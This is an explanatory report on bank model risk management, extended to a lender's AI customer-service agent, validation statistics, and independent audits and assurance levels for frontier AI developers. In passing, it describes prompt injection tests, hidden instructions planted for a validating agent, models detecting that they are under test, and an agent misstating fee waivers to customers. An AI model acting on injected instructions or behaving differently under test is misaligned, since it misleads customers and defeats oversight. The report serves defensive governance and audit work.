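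Britain and Canada have not followed the American change. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets out five principles in *SS1/23* (2023) and asks banks to treat model risk as a discipline in its own right. The statement has been in force since 17 May 2024 and applies only to firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. Deloitte's *From Principle to Practice* reports that the PRA left the treatment of other banks for later. Canada has gone furthest, with a guideline that explicitly covers AI. *Guideline E-23*, from the federal financial regulator, OSFI, takes effect on 1 May 2027. The law firm Torys notes in *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23 for AI governance* (2025) that the guideline applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers,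 and to all their models, whether built or bought. When firms asked for a narrower definition of a model, OSFI replied that it had left the definition "intentionally broad".

SR 26-2 is less than eight months old, so its effects are not yet visible. There is better evidence on how model risk management worked under the earlier, stricter rules.

### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, in this case bets on the creditworthiness of companies. The traders worked in London for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested surplus deposits. Their positions became so large that the affair became known as the "London Whale". The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2013), a letter from Senator Carl Levin to bank regulators, summarises the findings of the Senate inquiry he led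 into the affair. Between January and March, the face value of the portfolio tripled from about $51 billion to $157 billion.

The office had a limit on its value at risk (VaR), an estimate, at 95% or 99% confidence, of how much a portfolio could lose in one day under ordinary market conditions. The case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* describes how the office exceeded this limit four days in a row in January. On 30 January it switched to a new VaR model, and the reported risk immediately fell by half. The bank later discovered that staff had not implemented the new model properly, and went back to the old one.

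A risk committee at JPMorgan approved the new value-at-risk (VaR) model, but the bank never upgraded its systems to automate the calculations, according to the magazine CFO, which drew on the bank's own investigation. An internal group that reviewed the model found that it ran on spreadsheets and was "error prone". Henrico Dolfing (2024) quotes the bank's description of the daily work, in which staff copied and pasted data from one spreadsheet to another. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet snags* (2013) reports that a mistake in one formula lowered the VaR. The Senate report, excerpted in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, adds that the model's developer also operated it and that parts of it were untested.

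All of this broke the 2011 guidance, which was then nearly ten months old. The traders and analysts challenged only the model that made their portfolio look risky. The excerpts in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013) describe them attacking the accuracy of the bank's risk measures and proposing changes that would lower the results. Some of the office's risk managers did not feel independent enough to object to its practices.

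Another of the bank's models gave a much better warning. It estimated how much the office could lose over a year in a worst case, at 99% confidence, and at the end of February its estimate jumped to $6.3 billion. A senior risk manager called the result "garbage". A worst-case estimate doesn't forecast that the worst case will happen, and its closeness to the final loss is partly coincidence, so Levin's letter goes a little too far in treating the figure as an accurate prediction. But the estimate had risen more than 300% in under seven weeks, which was reason enough to pause and investigate. The traders made their largest purchases afterwards, in the second half of March.

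It is hard to say how much the VaR model contributed to the loss. The model was not used to choose the trades, and the traders also overvalued their positions, which hid $660 million of first-quarter losses. The new model removed a warning that the limit had been breached, but that warning might not have stopped the traders. According to the Senate report, managers largely ignored breaches or ended them by raising the limit.

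JPMorgan paid $1.02 billion in penalties, about a sixth of what it had lost on the trades. The case gives some support to both sides of the argument over SR 26-2. Detailed guidance did not prevent the failure, so more of it might not have helped. But the weak points included spreadsheets and reviewers without enough influence, and relaxing the guidance in those areas would be unwise. The VaR model would still count as a model under the 2026 definition because it rests on statistical theory, but a separate spreadsheet that only added up the traders' positions might not.

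### Do banks' models understate risk?

One scandal cannot show how common the problem is, but two studies looked at many banks. Both used a feature of the international Basel II banking rules that lets large banks calculate how much capital they need from their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Banks generally prefer to hold less of it, and a lower estimate saves them money by reducing the amount they need.

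*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied German corporate loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 had applied to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. These banks switched their loans to the models one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. They also estimated default probabilities for the loans they had not yet switched, but those estimates did not affect capital requirements.

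The researchers looked for companies that had borrowed from two banks in the same year, where only one bank's estimate affected that bank's required capital. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default within a year. The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower. At a typical level of risk, that cut required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The lower estimates were also wrong. Across the 45 banks, loans under the new system had an average predicted default rate of 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of them defaulted each year. If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

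Surprise at the financial crisis is unlikely to explain the gap, because the gap appeared in every year of the study, including the recovery, and did not appear in the same banks' estimates for their other loans. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans with the lower estimates, about 8.8% against 7.9%, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier. The interest rates are less certain than the other figures, because the researchers inferred them from repayments for a smaller set of loans.

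A model can underestimate defaults without anyone having falsified anything. Behn and colleagues found that the estimate for an existing borrower did not drop when its loan moved to the new system. The models underestimated defaults most for loans that banks made after the reform. The researchers' explanation is that the reform changed the banks' incentives, which made the models less accurate. They say explicitly that their paper is not about outright fraud.

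These models had already passed validation, which is the most worrying detail for anyone who relies on it. Supervisors had examined each model, and the banks had to validate it every year and correct it if defaults did not match its predictions. The models were even better than the others at telling risky borrowers from safe ones, but they underestimated the overall level of defaults. The lender's comparison of 400 with 480 is meant to catch this kind of error. Either the banks' validators missed it for five years, or they found it and could not get it fixed.

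*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared 15 banks in the United States that shared the same loans, using 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. Large corporate loans often come from a group of banks, each of which reports its own estimate of the borrower's risk to regulators. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same borrower. The estimates of a bank with little capital and one with plenty differed by as much as one percentage point, which could change the amount of a typical loan that counts towards capital requirements by 33%.

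Plosser and Santos followed each bank over time and found that the link between capital and reported risk remained, which is evidence against the explanation that some banks are simply more optimistic and hold less capital for that reason. The link was also stronger for private companies, where outsiders have less information to check an estimate. The estimates from banks with little capital explained the interest rates on the loans less well, which suggests that those banks knew more than they reported. The study is weaker than the German one because it compares banks' estimates with each other rather than with actual defaults, and because some of the banks were still in a trial period in which their estimates did not yet determine their capital.

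The lender may have no capital requirement to reduce, so it can't use either study to estimate how far off its own model is likely to be. But it has similar temptations, because a lower predicted default rate lets it approve more loans. If its sales staff earn a commission on each loan, they will be the least likely to object that the model underestimates defaults.

### Validators on the payroll

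Validators work for the company whose products they may have to stop. Suppose a validator at the lender delays a new credit model by three months, costing $500,000 in lost business. Everyone can see that cost and knows who caused it, but nobody will know if the delay prevented a failure. If the validator instead approves the model and it fails two years later, many people share the blame, and the validator may have left by then.

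The 2011 guidance says that validators should have no stake in whether a model passes, and that their pay should depend on the quality of their reviews. They also need explicit authority to take problems to senior managers, and a boss with enough standing to get those problems fixed. The 2026 guidance still asks for effective challenge, but says that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on where the validators sit in the organisation. This is reasonable, since putting validators in a separate department doesn't guarantee that they will challenge a model, and the developers' close colleagues sometimes will. But it makes independence harder to check, because reporting lines are easier to inspect than a reviewer's willingness to object.

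The lender's board can look at what the validators have achieved. The 2011 guidance suggests looking for cases in which the company changed a model, or restricted its use, because of a validation. If a team has approved all forty models it reviewed without conditions, its colleagues may build excellent models, but more likely the team has no influence. The board should also ask how many temporary exceptions have passed their deadline, and who extended them.

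The direction of changes to a model is another clue. Honest mistakes should fall on both sides, but the errors at JPMorgan and the German banks favoured the banks. For every change, the lender can record who asked for it and whether it raised or lowered the estimated risk. If both directions were equally likely, ten changes would all lower the estimate about once in a thousand times. There might be an innocent explanation, such as an old model that was too cautious, but the people who asked for the changes should not decide whether that explanation is true.

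## Applying model risk management to generative AI and agents

The lender's service agent falls outside the American guidance on model risk. In a footnote to SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC exclude generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Generative AI produces new content, such as the agent's replies to customers. In the same footnote, the agencies tell banks to let their own risk management and governance practices determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance. The lender therefore still has to control the agent, but must work out the procedure itself.

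Many commentators took the exclusion as a sign that regulators were stepping back, but American Banker's opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework. Either way, the agencies are relying on practices that many companies may not have. In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) report that 88% of the finance professionals they polled had no working governance framework for agentic AI. The poll is weak evidence because the respondents selected themselves on LinkedIn. Aldridge and Krawciw also found that only 24 of 75 large US money managers that disclosed AI use in regulatory filings reported a formal governance policy, though others may have unreported ones.

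### Regulators return to the question

In April the OCC announced that the agencies would soon issue a request for information about model risk management, particularly banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In July CRA still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it since.

Regulators have nonetheless begun to raise AI in routine bank examinations, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September. Later that month, attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that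 AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

The most detailed text so far is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners dated 4 November. The title is the US government's new name for AI. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), notes that the framework sets no enforceable requirements for banks but indicates what examiners may look at.

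The OCC's main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible harm from an agent's failure or misuse grows, even if the technology is simple. A rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. SR 26-2 excludes simple rule-based software from its definition of a model, so a bank that relied on it alone could overlook the payment agent.

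### Where the usual checks stop working

Validation of a credit model tacitly assumes that the model takes a fixed list of inputs, such as income and existing debts, and returns one number. The service agent takes whatever a customer types, adds documents it has looked up, and responds with text and actions. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) point out in *Recursive Governance* that an agent can also respond to identical prompts with different sequences of actions, because every step of its reasoning involves chance. A validator who sees it handle a request correctly once therefore can't assume that it will do so again.

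The agent's purpose can change without any change to the model. If someone in marketing adds a line to the agent's instructions telling it to mention a new loan, an agent that used to answer questions now sells credit. The version can change too, and the lender may have no part in it. Narayanan and Nagaraj note that a model a bank fully validated yesterday may be running on different weights today, because the developer updates on its own schedule. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training.)

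The lender cannot see those weights. It can still vary the inputs, but the wording of a complaint has no obvious equivalent to a small, well-defined change such as a 1% cut in income. It is also not always clear what counts as an error. A borrower either defaults or doesn't, but whether the agent gave a misleading explanation of an early repayment fee is a judgement for someone who knows the contract, and two such people may disagree.

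Independent testing, limits on use and monitoring are all still useful for the agent, so *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) goes too far in concluding that the stages of model risk management are ineffective for generative AI. Even the credit model went wrong when a new broker brought in different customers. The main difficulty is that a test result for the agent goes out of date much sooner than one for the credit model and covers much less of what the agent might do. The OCC takes a middle position. In Morrison Foerster's summary, some of the old principles may be instructive, but a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to how fast a system changes and how much it depends on outside suppliers.

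### Controlling the whole system

The lender has to validate the foundation model together with its instructions, the documents it can read and the tools it can use, since a fault in any of these can harm a customer. Morrison Foerster lists what a bank may write down before launch: what the agent is and isn't for, who may use it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. For the service agent, the inventory entry might look like this:

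| Field | The lender's entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer questions about existing loans; change addresses and payment dates |
| Forbidden | Offering new loans; changing interest rates; waiving fees above $50 |
| Components | Foundation model and version, instructions, document library, connecting software |
| Tools | Read the customer's contract; edit the address; move a payment by up to 14 days |
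| Human approval | Any other change to an account |
| Suspension | The head of customer service can switch the agent off; call centre staff take over |
| New tests after | A new model version, edited instructions, a new tool or new documents |

If a lender writes "never waive a fee above $50" into an agent's instructions, the control is weak, because the agent may misread the rule or a persistent customer may talk it into an exception. The lender can instead have the software around the agent reject any larger waiver. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026) argues in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* that such limits belong in the surrounding software, and that testers should attack that software directly. Testers who only watch the agent obey a rule can't tell whether the software would stop it from breaking the rule.

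An agent that is blocked from waiving a $200 fee can still tell a customer that the lender has waived it. After the Air Canada ruling, the lender should expect to be held responsible for that statement. The lender could reduce this risk by having the software insert fees and interest rates from the customer's contract instead of letting the agent write them.

Requiring human approval for everything is expensive for the lender. At two minutes each, a million conversations would take about 33,000 hours a year, or roughly twenty full-time employees. If only 2% of conversations lead to a change that needs approval, the total falls to about 670 hours. Morrison Foerster distinguishes "human in the loop", where a person approves an action before it happens, from "human on the loop", where a person watches and can step in. The second is cheaper but needs someone with the time and authority to intervene.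 Either can become a formality. The lender can test for this by inserting a few requests that staff should refuse and counting how many they approve.

For scenario tests, validators write situations that the agent might handle badly, such as a customer who insists that an employee already agreed to a lower rate. The tests should include prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a message or document. For the riskiest agents, Narayanan and Nagaraj propose testing for prompt injection, trying extreme values for every setting the agent can pass to a tool, and recording at least 500 examples of the agent's reasoning as a baseline for later comparison. For agents in the lowest risk tier, they propose only a check on the pattern of outputs.

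Logs should record the conversation, the model version, the documents and tools the agent used, and any approval. The lender can use these logs to find every customer affected by a fault. It can also use them to explain in a dispute how the agent works, which Air Canada failed to do.

After each vendor update, an agent should count as unvalidated until it passes its tests again. Narayanan and Nagaraj would automate this by regularly checking which version the developer is running and blocking any agent whose validation has lapsed, along with every agent that depends on it. In their simulation of a company with 17 agents, when one agent failed, the system blocked the six that depended on it and left the other ten running. This result follows from the rule they programmed, so it doesn't show that the system would prevent losses at a real company. More usefully, they found that one common way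 of calibrating an alarm for changes in an agent's reasoning flagged roughly 90% of the normal agents in the riskiest tier, and staff would soon learn to ignore an alarm like that.

The lender can't enforce any of this if it isn't told when the developer changes the model. It should ask the developer for a fixed version and advance notice of updates, though a small customer may not get either. In September the US agencies also proposed new guidance on managing suppliers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

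### How many tests are enough?

Suppose the lender wants to show that the agent's errors are rarer than one in 20,000 conversations, the rate in our example. If *p* is the true error rate and the tests are independent, the chance that *n* tests in a row all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the lender can rule out any error rate for which that chance is below 5%. Ahmadi Achachlouei gives the highest rate that remains as

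1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is very close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. To get this bound down to one in 20,000, the lender needs about 60,000 tests without a single error.

| Tests, all without error | Highest error rate not ruled out | Errors a year at that rate | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | $80 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $8 million |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 50 | $400,000 |

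A validation report with 3,000 clean tests does not rule out a yearly loss twenty times as large as the lender expects. The agent would also have trouble passing the longer test, which requires 60,000 conversations without an error. If its true error rate is exactly one in 20,000, it has only a 5% chance of passing. It would have to be ten times as reliable to have about a 74% chance.

Even 60,000 tests may be too few. If the testers produce them by rewording 600 situations a hundred times each, the tests are not independent, and Ahmadi Achachlouei would count each group of variants as a cluster. In the worst case, the lender learns no more than it would from 600 tests, which are consistent with an error rate as high as one in 200. If the people or software marking the tests overlook half of the errors, the lender needs 120,000 tests. The test conversations also have to resemble those with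 real customers, and some models can detect that they are being tested. The lender has to start the count again after the next vendor update.

For these reasons, the lender shouldn't rely on testing alone to show that rare errors are rare enough. Testing is much better at finding common faults, since 300 tests have a 95% chance of revealing a fault that affects 1% of conversations. Limiting the damage from rare errors is easier than showing how rare they are. If the lender could cap the loss from any one error at $500, even an error rate of one in 1,000 would cost it no more than $500,000 a year.

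### How quickly must the lender find a fault?

Suppose the systematic fault in our example affects 5% of conversations, each with a different customer. The agent holds about 2,740 conversations a day, so the fault harms about 137 customers and costs $1.1 million each day. If the lender catches the fault after seven days, about 960 customers have been harmed, at a cost of $7.7 million. If nobody notices, the fault reaches 5,000 customers in a little over five weeks and costs $40 million.

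Waiting for complaints could easily take that long, because a customer may not discover a wrong answer until the next statement arrives. The lender could instead have staff read a random sample of conversations. If a fault affects 5% of conversations, staff who read 60 a day have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case on the first day. At five minutes per conversation and $40 an hour, this costs $73,000 a year. If it takes one day to find the fault and another to switch the agent off, the loss falls from $40 million to about $2.2 million. Since the fault has a 1% chance of occurring each year, the reviews reduce the expected loss by about $380,000 a year.

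With the same sample, reviewers take about ten days to find a rarer fault, one in 0.5% of conversations, with 95% confidence. But that fault harms only about 14 customers a day, so the total is again about 137. The total depends on the share of conversations that staff read. If they read twice as many, they halve the number of customers harmed before they are likely to notice the fault.

All this depends on reviewers recognising the fault when they see it. An agent that misreads a contract may write a clear, polite and wrong answer, and a reviewer who doesn't open the contract will miss the mistake. Customer satisfaction scores help even less, because they may well rise when the agent promises overly generous terms. Morrison Foerster makes a similar point in its summary of the OCC framework, under which monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm.

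### Using AI to validate models

AI agents might also do some of the validators' work, such as reading a model's documentation, running tests and drafting findings. But comparing such an agent with manual validation may overstate the agent's contribution, because much of the improvement could come from organizing the records and automating standard tests. Ahmadi Achachlouei's paper, published in November 2026, proposes a way to separate the agent's contribution from these other improvements.

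It sets up three stages: current validation practice, an automated workflow with fixed tests and organised records but no language model, and the same workflow with an AI agent added for one task. The difference between the first and second stages measures the effect of ordinary automation. The agent gets credit for detection only if it finds a fault that the second stage missed.

Ahmadi Achachlouei tested the scoring on six versions of an invented credit model, four of which contained a total of five faults. The automated workflow reported three of the faults and missed two. In one of the missed faults, the model predicted 20 defaults in a group of borrowers that had 45, but the developer had described the predictions as acceptable. In the other, a study of the model's inputs lacked the evidence needed to compare the model's effects on different groups in each district.

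The "validators" were five scripts that followed fixed rules, not AI agents. One repeated what the automated workflow had reported, another requested more evidence in every case, a third flagged harmless differences as faults, and a fourth accepted whatever the developer wrote. All four got the same conventional score, three faults out of five, and the workflow had already found all three. Ordinary automation therefore accounted for all of the apparent gain from these four scripts. The fifth script found all five faults, but only because Ahmadi Achachlouei had written the right answers into it.

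The lender therefore can't learn from the study what share of a real agent's gains would come from automation, but the study does show how easily a poor evaluation could mislead the lender. When Ahmadi Achachlouei added a check for each group of borrowers to the workflow, the script that merely repeated the workflow's reports reported four faults instead of three, even though the script hadn't changed. Earlier versions of the evaluation also passed all their own checks despite containing nine defects.

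A standard check that compares predicted and actual defaults for each group of borrowers would have caught the 45 defaults, and would also catch the problem with the broker's customers. It makes sense for the lender to automate such checks before paying for an agent. Ahmadi Achachlouei also calculates when an agent would pay for itself. If an agent costs $100,000 to set up and $100 per validation, and staff cost $150 an hour, it has to save 67 hours per validation if the lender does ten validations, or 14 hours if the lender does fifty, after subtracting the time people spend checking the agent's work.

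An agent should not have the authority to approve a model or skip a test. The developer's documents could contain hidden instructions for the agent, and an agent built on the same foundation model as the system under review may have the same blind spots.

### Three lines of defence at AI developers

Banks divide responsibility for risk among three lines of defence. The first is the people who build and use a model, the second is the validators, and the third is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two. The lender can apply this structure to its agent with little change, but the agent's safety also depends on how the developer of the foundation model organises its own controls.

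Jonas Schuett's *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023) proposes the same division for AI companies. Research and product teams would be responsible for the risks of what they build, a separate risk function would advise and challenge them, and internal auditors would report to the board on whether the arrangement works. Before an update to the foundation model, for example, the product team would run the safety tests and the risk function would question the results. The auditors would later check whether anyone had lowered a pass mark to meet a release date. Schuett expects the division to reveal risks that nobody is covering and to give the board information that doesn't come from the managers it oversees.

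The case for a third line is stronger at a frontier developer than at the lender, because a mistake in the foundation model can affect all of the developer's customers at once. *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (Schuett, 2023) adds that models can develop dangerous abilities that no one expects or notices. Schuett also accepts that internal audit slows work down, can be captured by senior managers, and is only as good as the auditors' ability to spot bad practice. Few people understand frontier models well enough to audit the teams that build them, and those who do may prefer building models to auditing.

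Little public evidence shows how far AI developers have adopted the three lines, and none shows whether the three lines reduce harm at those companies. Schuett wrote in 2023 that frontier developers did not seem to follow best practice in risk governance. Six large companies have since promised the White House to form internal safety teams, but a safety team isn't necessarily a second line. If it reports to the executive who decides when to release a product, it may feel no freer to object than some risk managers in JPMorgan's London office did.

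The lender can ask its developer who can delay a release, whom that person reports to, and when they last delayed one. It can also ask whether internal auditors have examined the process for approving updates. A developer may refuse to answer a customer that pays it only $200,000 a year.

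## Commissioning and reading an independent audit

A developer that won't answer a small customer's questions may still allow an independent audit and publish the results, which the lender can read. The lender may also need to commission its own audit. Suppose a chain of furniture shops wants to offer the lender's loans to its customers, but won't let the service agent deal with them until an outsider has checked the agent. The lender has logs, test results and a validation report, but its own staff produced them all.

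### What to settle before the audit starts

The lender and the shops first have to agree on what the auditor will examine. It could be the foundation model, the product (the agent with its instructions, documents and tools) or the organisation, which includes how the lender approves changes and when it switches the agent off. If the scope is narrow, an auditor can be right about the system they examined and still give a false picture of the company's risk, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, the lender might submit the agent on its website while a second version in a broker's app can waive much larger fees. Or the auditor might approve two parts that are safe separately but not together, such as an agent that can read any customer's contract and a mailing tool that sends whatever the agent writes.

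The next step is to choose the audit criteria. An auditor who only checks whether the lender follows its own rules can give a good report to a lender with bad rules. If those rules let the agent waive fees of up to $5,000, an agent that did so every day would pass. Someone therefore has to judge the rules themselves against the law, an industry standard or the shops' own requirements. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria that were detailed enough. They want auditors to choose their own tests and write down the pass marks before seeing any results, so that nobody can change them afterwards.

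The contract should also say how many cases the auditor will check. If 2% of the agent's million conversations a year lead to a change that needs human approval, the lender should have 20,000 approvals on file for the year. An auditor who checks 60 of these changes at random and finds an approval for each can be 95% confident only that at most 970 of the 20,000 (4.9%) lack one. To lower that limit to 100, the auditor would have to check about 600 changes and find an approval for each.

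An audit also depends on how much access the auditor has. With black-box access, auditors can only send messages to a system and read its replies. With white-box access, they can inspect everything inside it, including the weights. Grey-box access is anything in between. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of frontier models had only black-box access at the end of 2025. The lender can open its logs, contracts and approval records to the auditor, but not the foundation model, which the developer keeps private. Brundage and colleagues consider an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model fully credible only if someone has also audited the model. The auditor should also confirm that the agent under test is the one customers use, and keep the test questions secret so that the lender can't prepare the agent for them.

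How often the auditor should return depends on how fast the audited parts of the system change. The lender's approval process changes slowly, so a yearly check may be enough. After a new model version or a serious incident, the auditor should recheck whatever it affects. The agent's instructions can change on any day, and only software that monitors them continuously will detect a change in time.

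Few people can do every part of an independent audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers exploit them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. Neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's work. The lender could hire one lead auditor who brings in specialists and takes responsibility for the whole report. The lender should avoid any firm that helped design its controls. Since the lender will probably pay for the audit, the fee must at least not depend on the result.

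Finally, the contract should specify who can read the report. Brundage and colleagues would give the full version to the board and publish a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. The shops need more detail than that, and they should secure the right to it before the audit starts, because the lender will be less willing to share a bad result.

The lender should see a draft so that it can correct factual errors, and it may also want time to make repairs. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants its outside assessors to allow time to fix the problems they find before publication. Such a delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use. But if the final report describes only the repaired system, readers won't learn that the company had missed the fault.

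### The terms of a real assessment

OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, shows how much depends on such terms. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have six weeks' access, from early December 2026, to a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They are to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They can read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), selected tests and many transcripts of earlier test runs.

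Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the individual staff members, decides on any request for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report. Transluce also may not publish results about internal-only models. If Transluce found that such a model deceives people, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would read about it in the unredacted findings, but the public would not. But Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers will know about some of the gaps.

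OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names three more assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Many AI safety researchers think the new programme falls far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) shares the criticism but welcomes the pilot because it is voluntary. Anthropic's announced arrangement goes further. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has started to give a METR team "employee-like access", and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

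### What a pass means

*Mind the Gap*, a paper from Stanford University, applies the word "assurance" to everything from assessments and audits to certification, and to the quality of products, organisations and even professionals. When a supplier says that its AI has passed, it could mean any of the following:

| Check | What the checker examines | What a pass means | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
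| Audit | Evidence for stated claims, within an agreed scope | The claims held up, as far as the auditor could see | Anything outside the scope, and later changes |
| Certification of a management system | The organisation's procedures for handling AI | It has suitable procedures and follows them | Whether any particular AI system works well |
| Technical evaluation | How one version behaves in tests | The tests did not reveal the failures they looked for | Rare faults, other versions, and the company's controls |
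| Legally required conformity check | Whether a system meets the legal requirements | Whoever did the check concluded that it does | Whether an outsider was involved, and risks the law does not cover |

The main standard for certifying an AI management system is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It requires an organisation to have an AI policy, clear responsibilities, risk assessments, monitoring and a way to correct mistakes. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter visit from the certifier each year. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers the certifiers' competence and how they run their audits. A company choosing a certifier can ask whether an accreditation body has checked the certifier against ISO/IEC 42006.

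The lender could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while its agent misread 5% of contracts, as long as it had proper procedures for finding such faults and followed them. The certificate would still give the shops some evidence of how the lender manages its AI, because a company with no monitoring and nobody in charge of its AI shouldn't get one. But the shops should read the certificate's scope, since a certificate that covers only the credit-scoring department is no evidence about the agent.

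The EU's AI Act treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires a conformity assessment before a company sells it or puts it to use. Fortune (2026) describes this assessment as external, but the Act lets the provider do it for most high-risk systems, including credit scoring. If the lender operated in the EU, its own staff could assess the scoring model and sign the declaration of conformity. That would be model risk management with legal consequences, so the shops could not treat it as an independent audit.

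### Four levels of confidence

Two audits with the same scope can deserve different amounts of trust. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this difference. A level describes how sure the auditor is, not how well the company did, so an audit at a very high level could still find that a company's safeguards are poor. The levels are meant for frontier developers, so they fit the lender's supplier better than the lender.

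The difference between them would show if the foundation model's developer secretly ran a second version for one large customer, with the safety filters switched off.

At **AAL-1** (limited assurance), auditors examine one system. They can query several versions of it, read its chains of thought and turn its safety filters on and off. They also receive limited internal information, such as an organisation chart and written statements about training. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. For nearly everything else they rely on the company's statements, so they would not learn of the secret version.

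At **AAL-2** (moderate assurance), auditors get grey-box access to the most important systems, samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions, and interviews with staff in several departments. They repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They can therefore catch sloppy work and notice when a company reports only its best results. But they still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they would find the secret version only if a sample happened to include it.

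At **AAL-3** (high assurance), auditors have white-box access to all models and may examine any system or decision. Software monitors the developer continuously, and the auditors account for the computing power the developer uses. The developer would have trouble hiding a second version of a model, because it would have to explain the computing power that version used. The auditors still have to trust that the monitoring works and that at least one of them is honest and competent. A developer that had tampered with the monitoring might still deceive them.

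**AAL-4** (very high assurance) borrows methods from arms control verification. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, test samples of the hardware for tampering, and use logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Employees can earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. These measures aim to rule out any significant deception, even by a rich company that uses every chance to cheat. A trick that no one has thought of or an unknown flaw in the cryptography could still let deception go undetected.

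| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | Can auditors rule out deception? | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | No | Feasible, with early pilots completed |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | No | Early to mid-2026, with work on methods and on protecting trade secrets |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most of it, but not the most sophisticated | Very difficult; possibly early 2027 with heavy investment |
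| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Yes, apart from unknown techniques | Not feasible; possibly late 2027 with heavy investment |

The cost estimates are very uncertain, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, but they help show who should pay for which audits. If an audit halved the 1% yearly chance of the lender's $40 million fault, it would save an expected $200,000 a year, less than the cheapest audit in the table. The lender would need a narrower check, or a partner whose business was worth the extra cost. A developer with 5,000 business customers could spread the cost of a $500,000 audit at $100 each, and each customer could use the result.

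Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. An AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit under many accounting standards. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they stand to benefit from more auditing, although they are open about how little the lower levels can establish.

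### METR's review of an Anthropic report

METR's (2026) review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows what an assessment near the bottom of this scale can achieve. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey about how people used the model.

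METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim. The survey was small, and its questions were too coarse and had wording problems. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating it completely.

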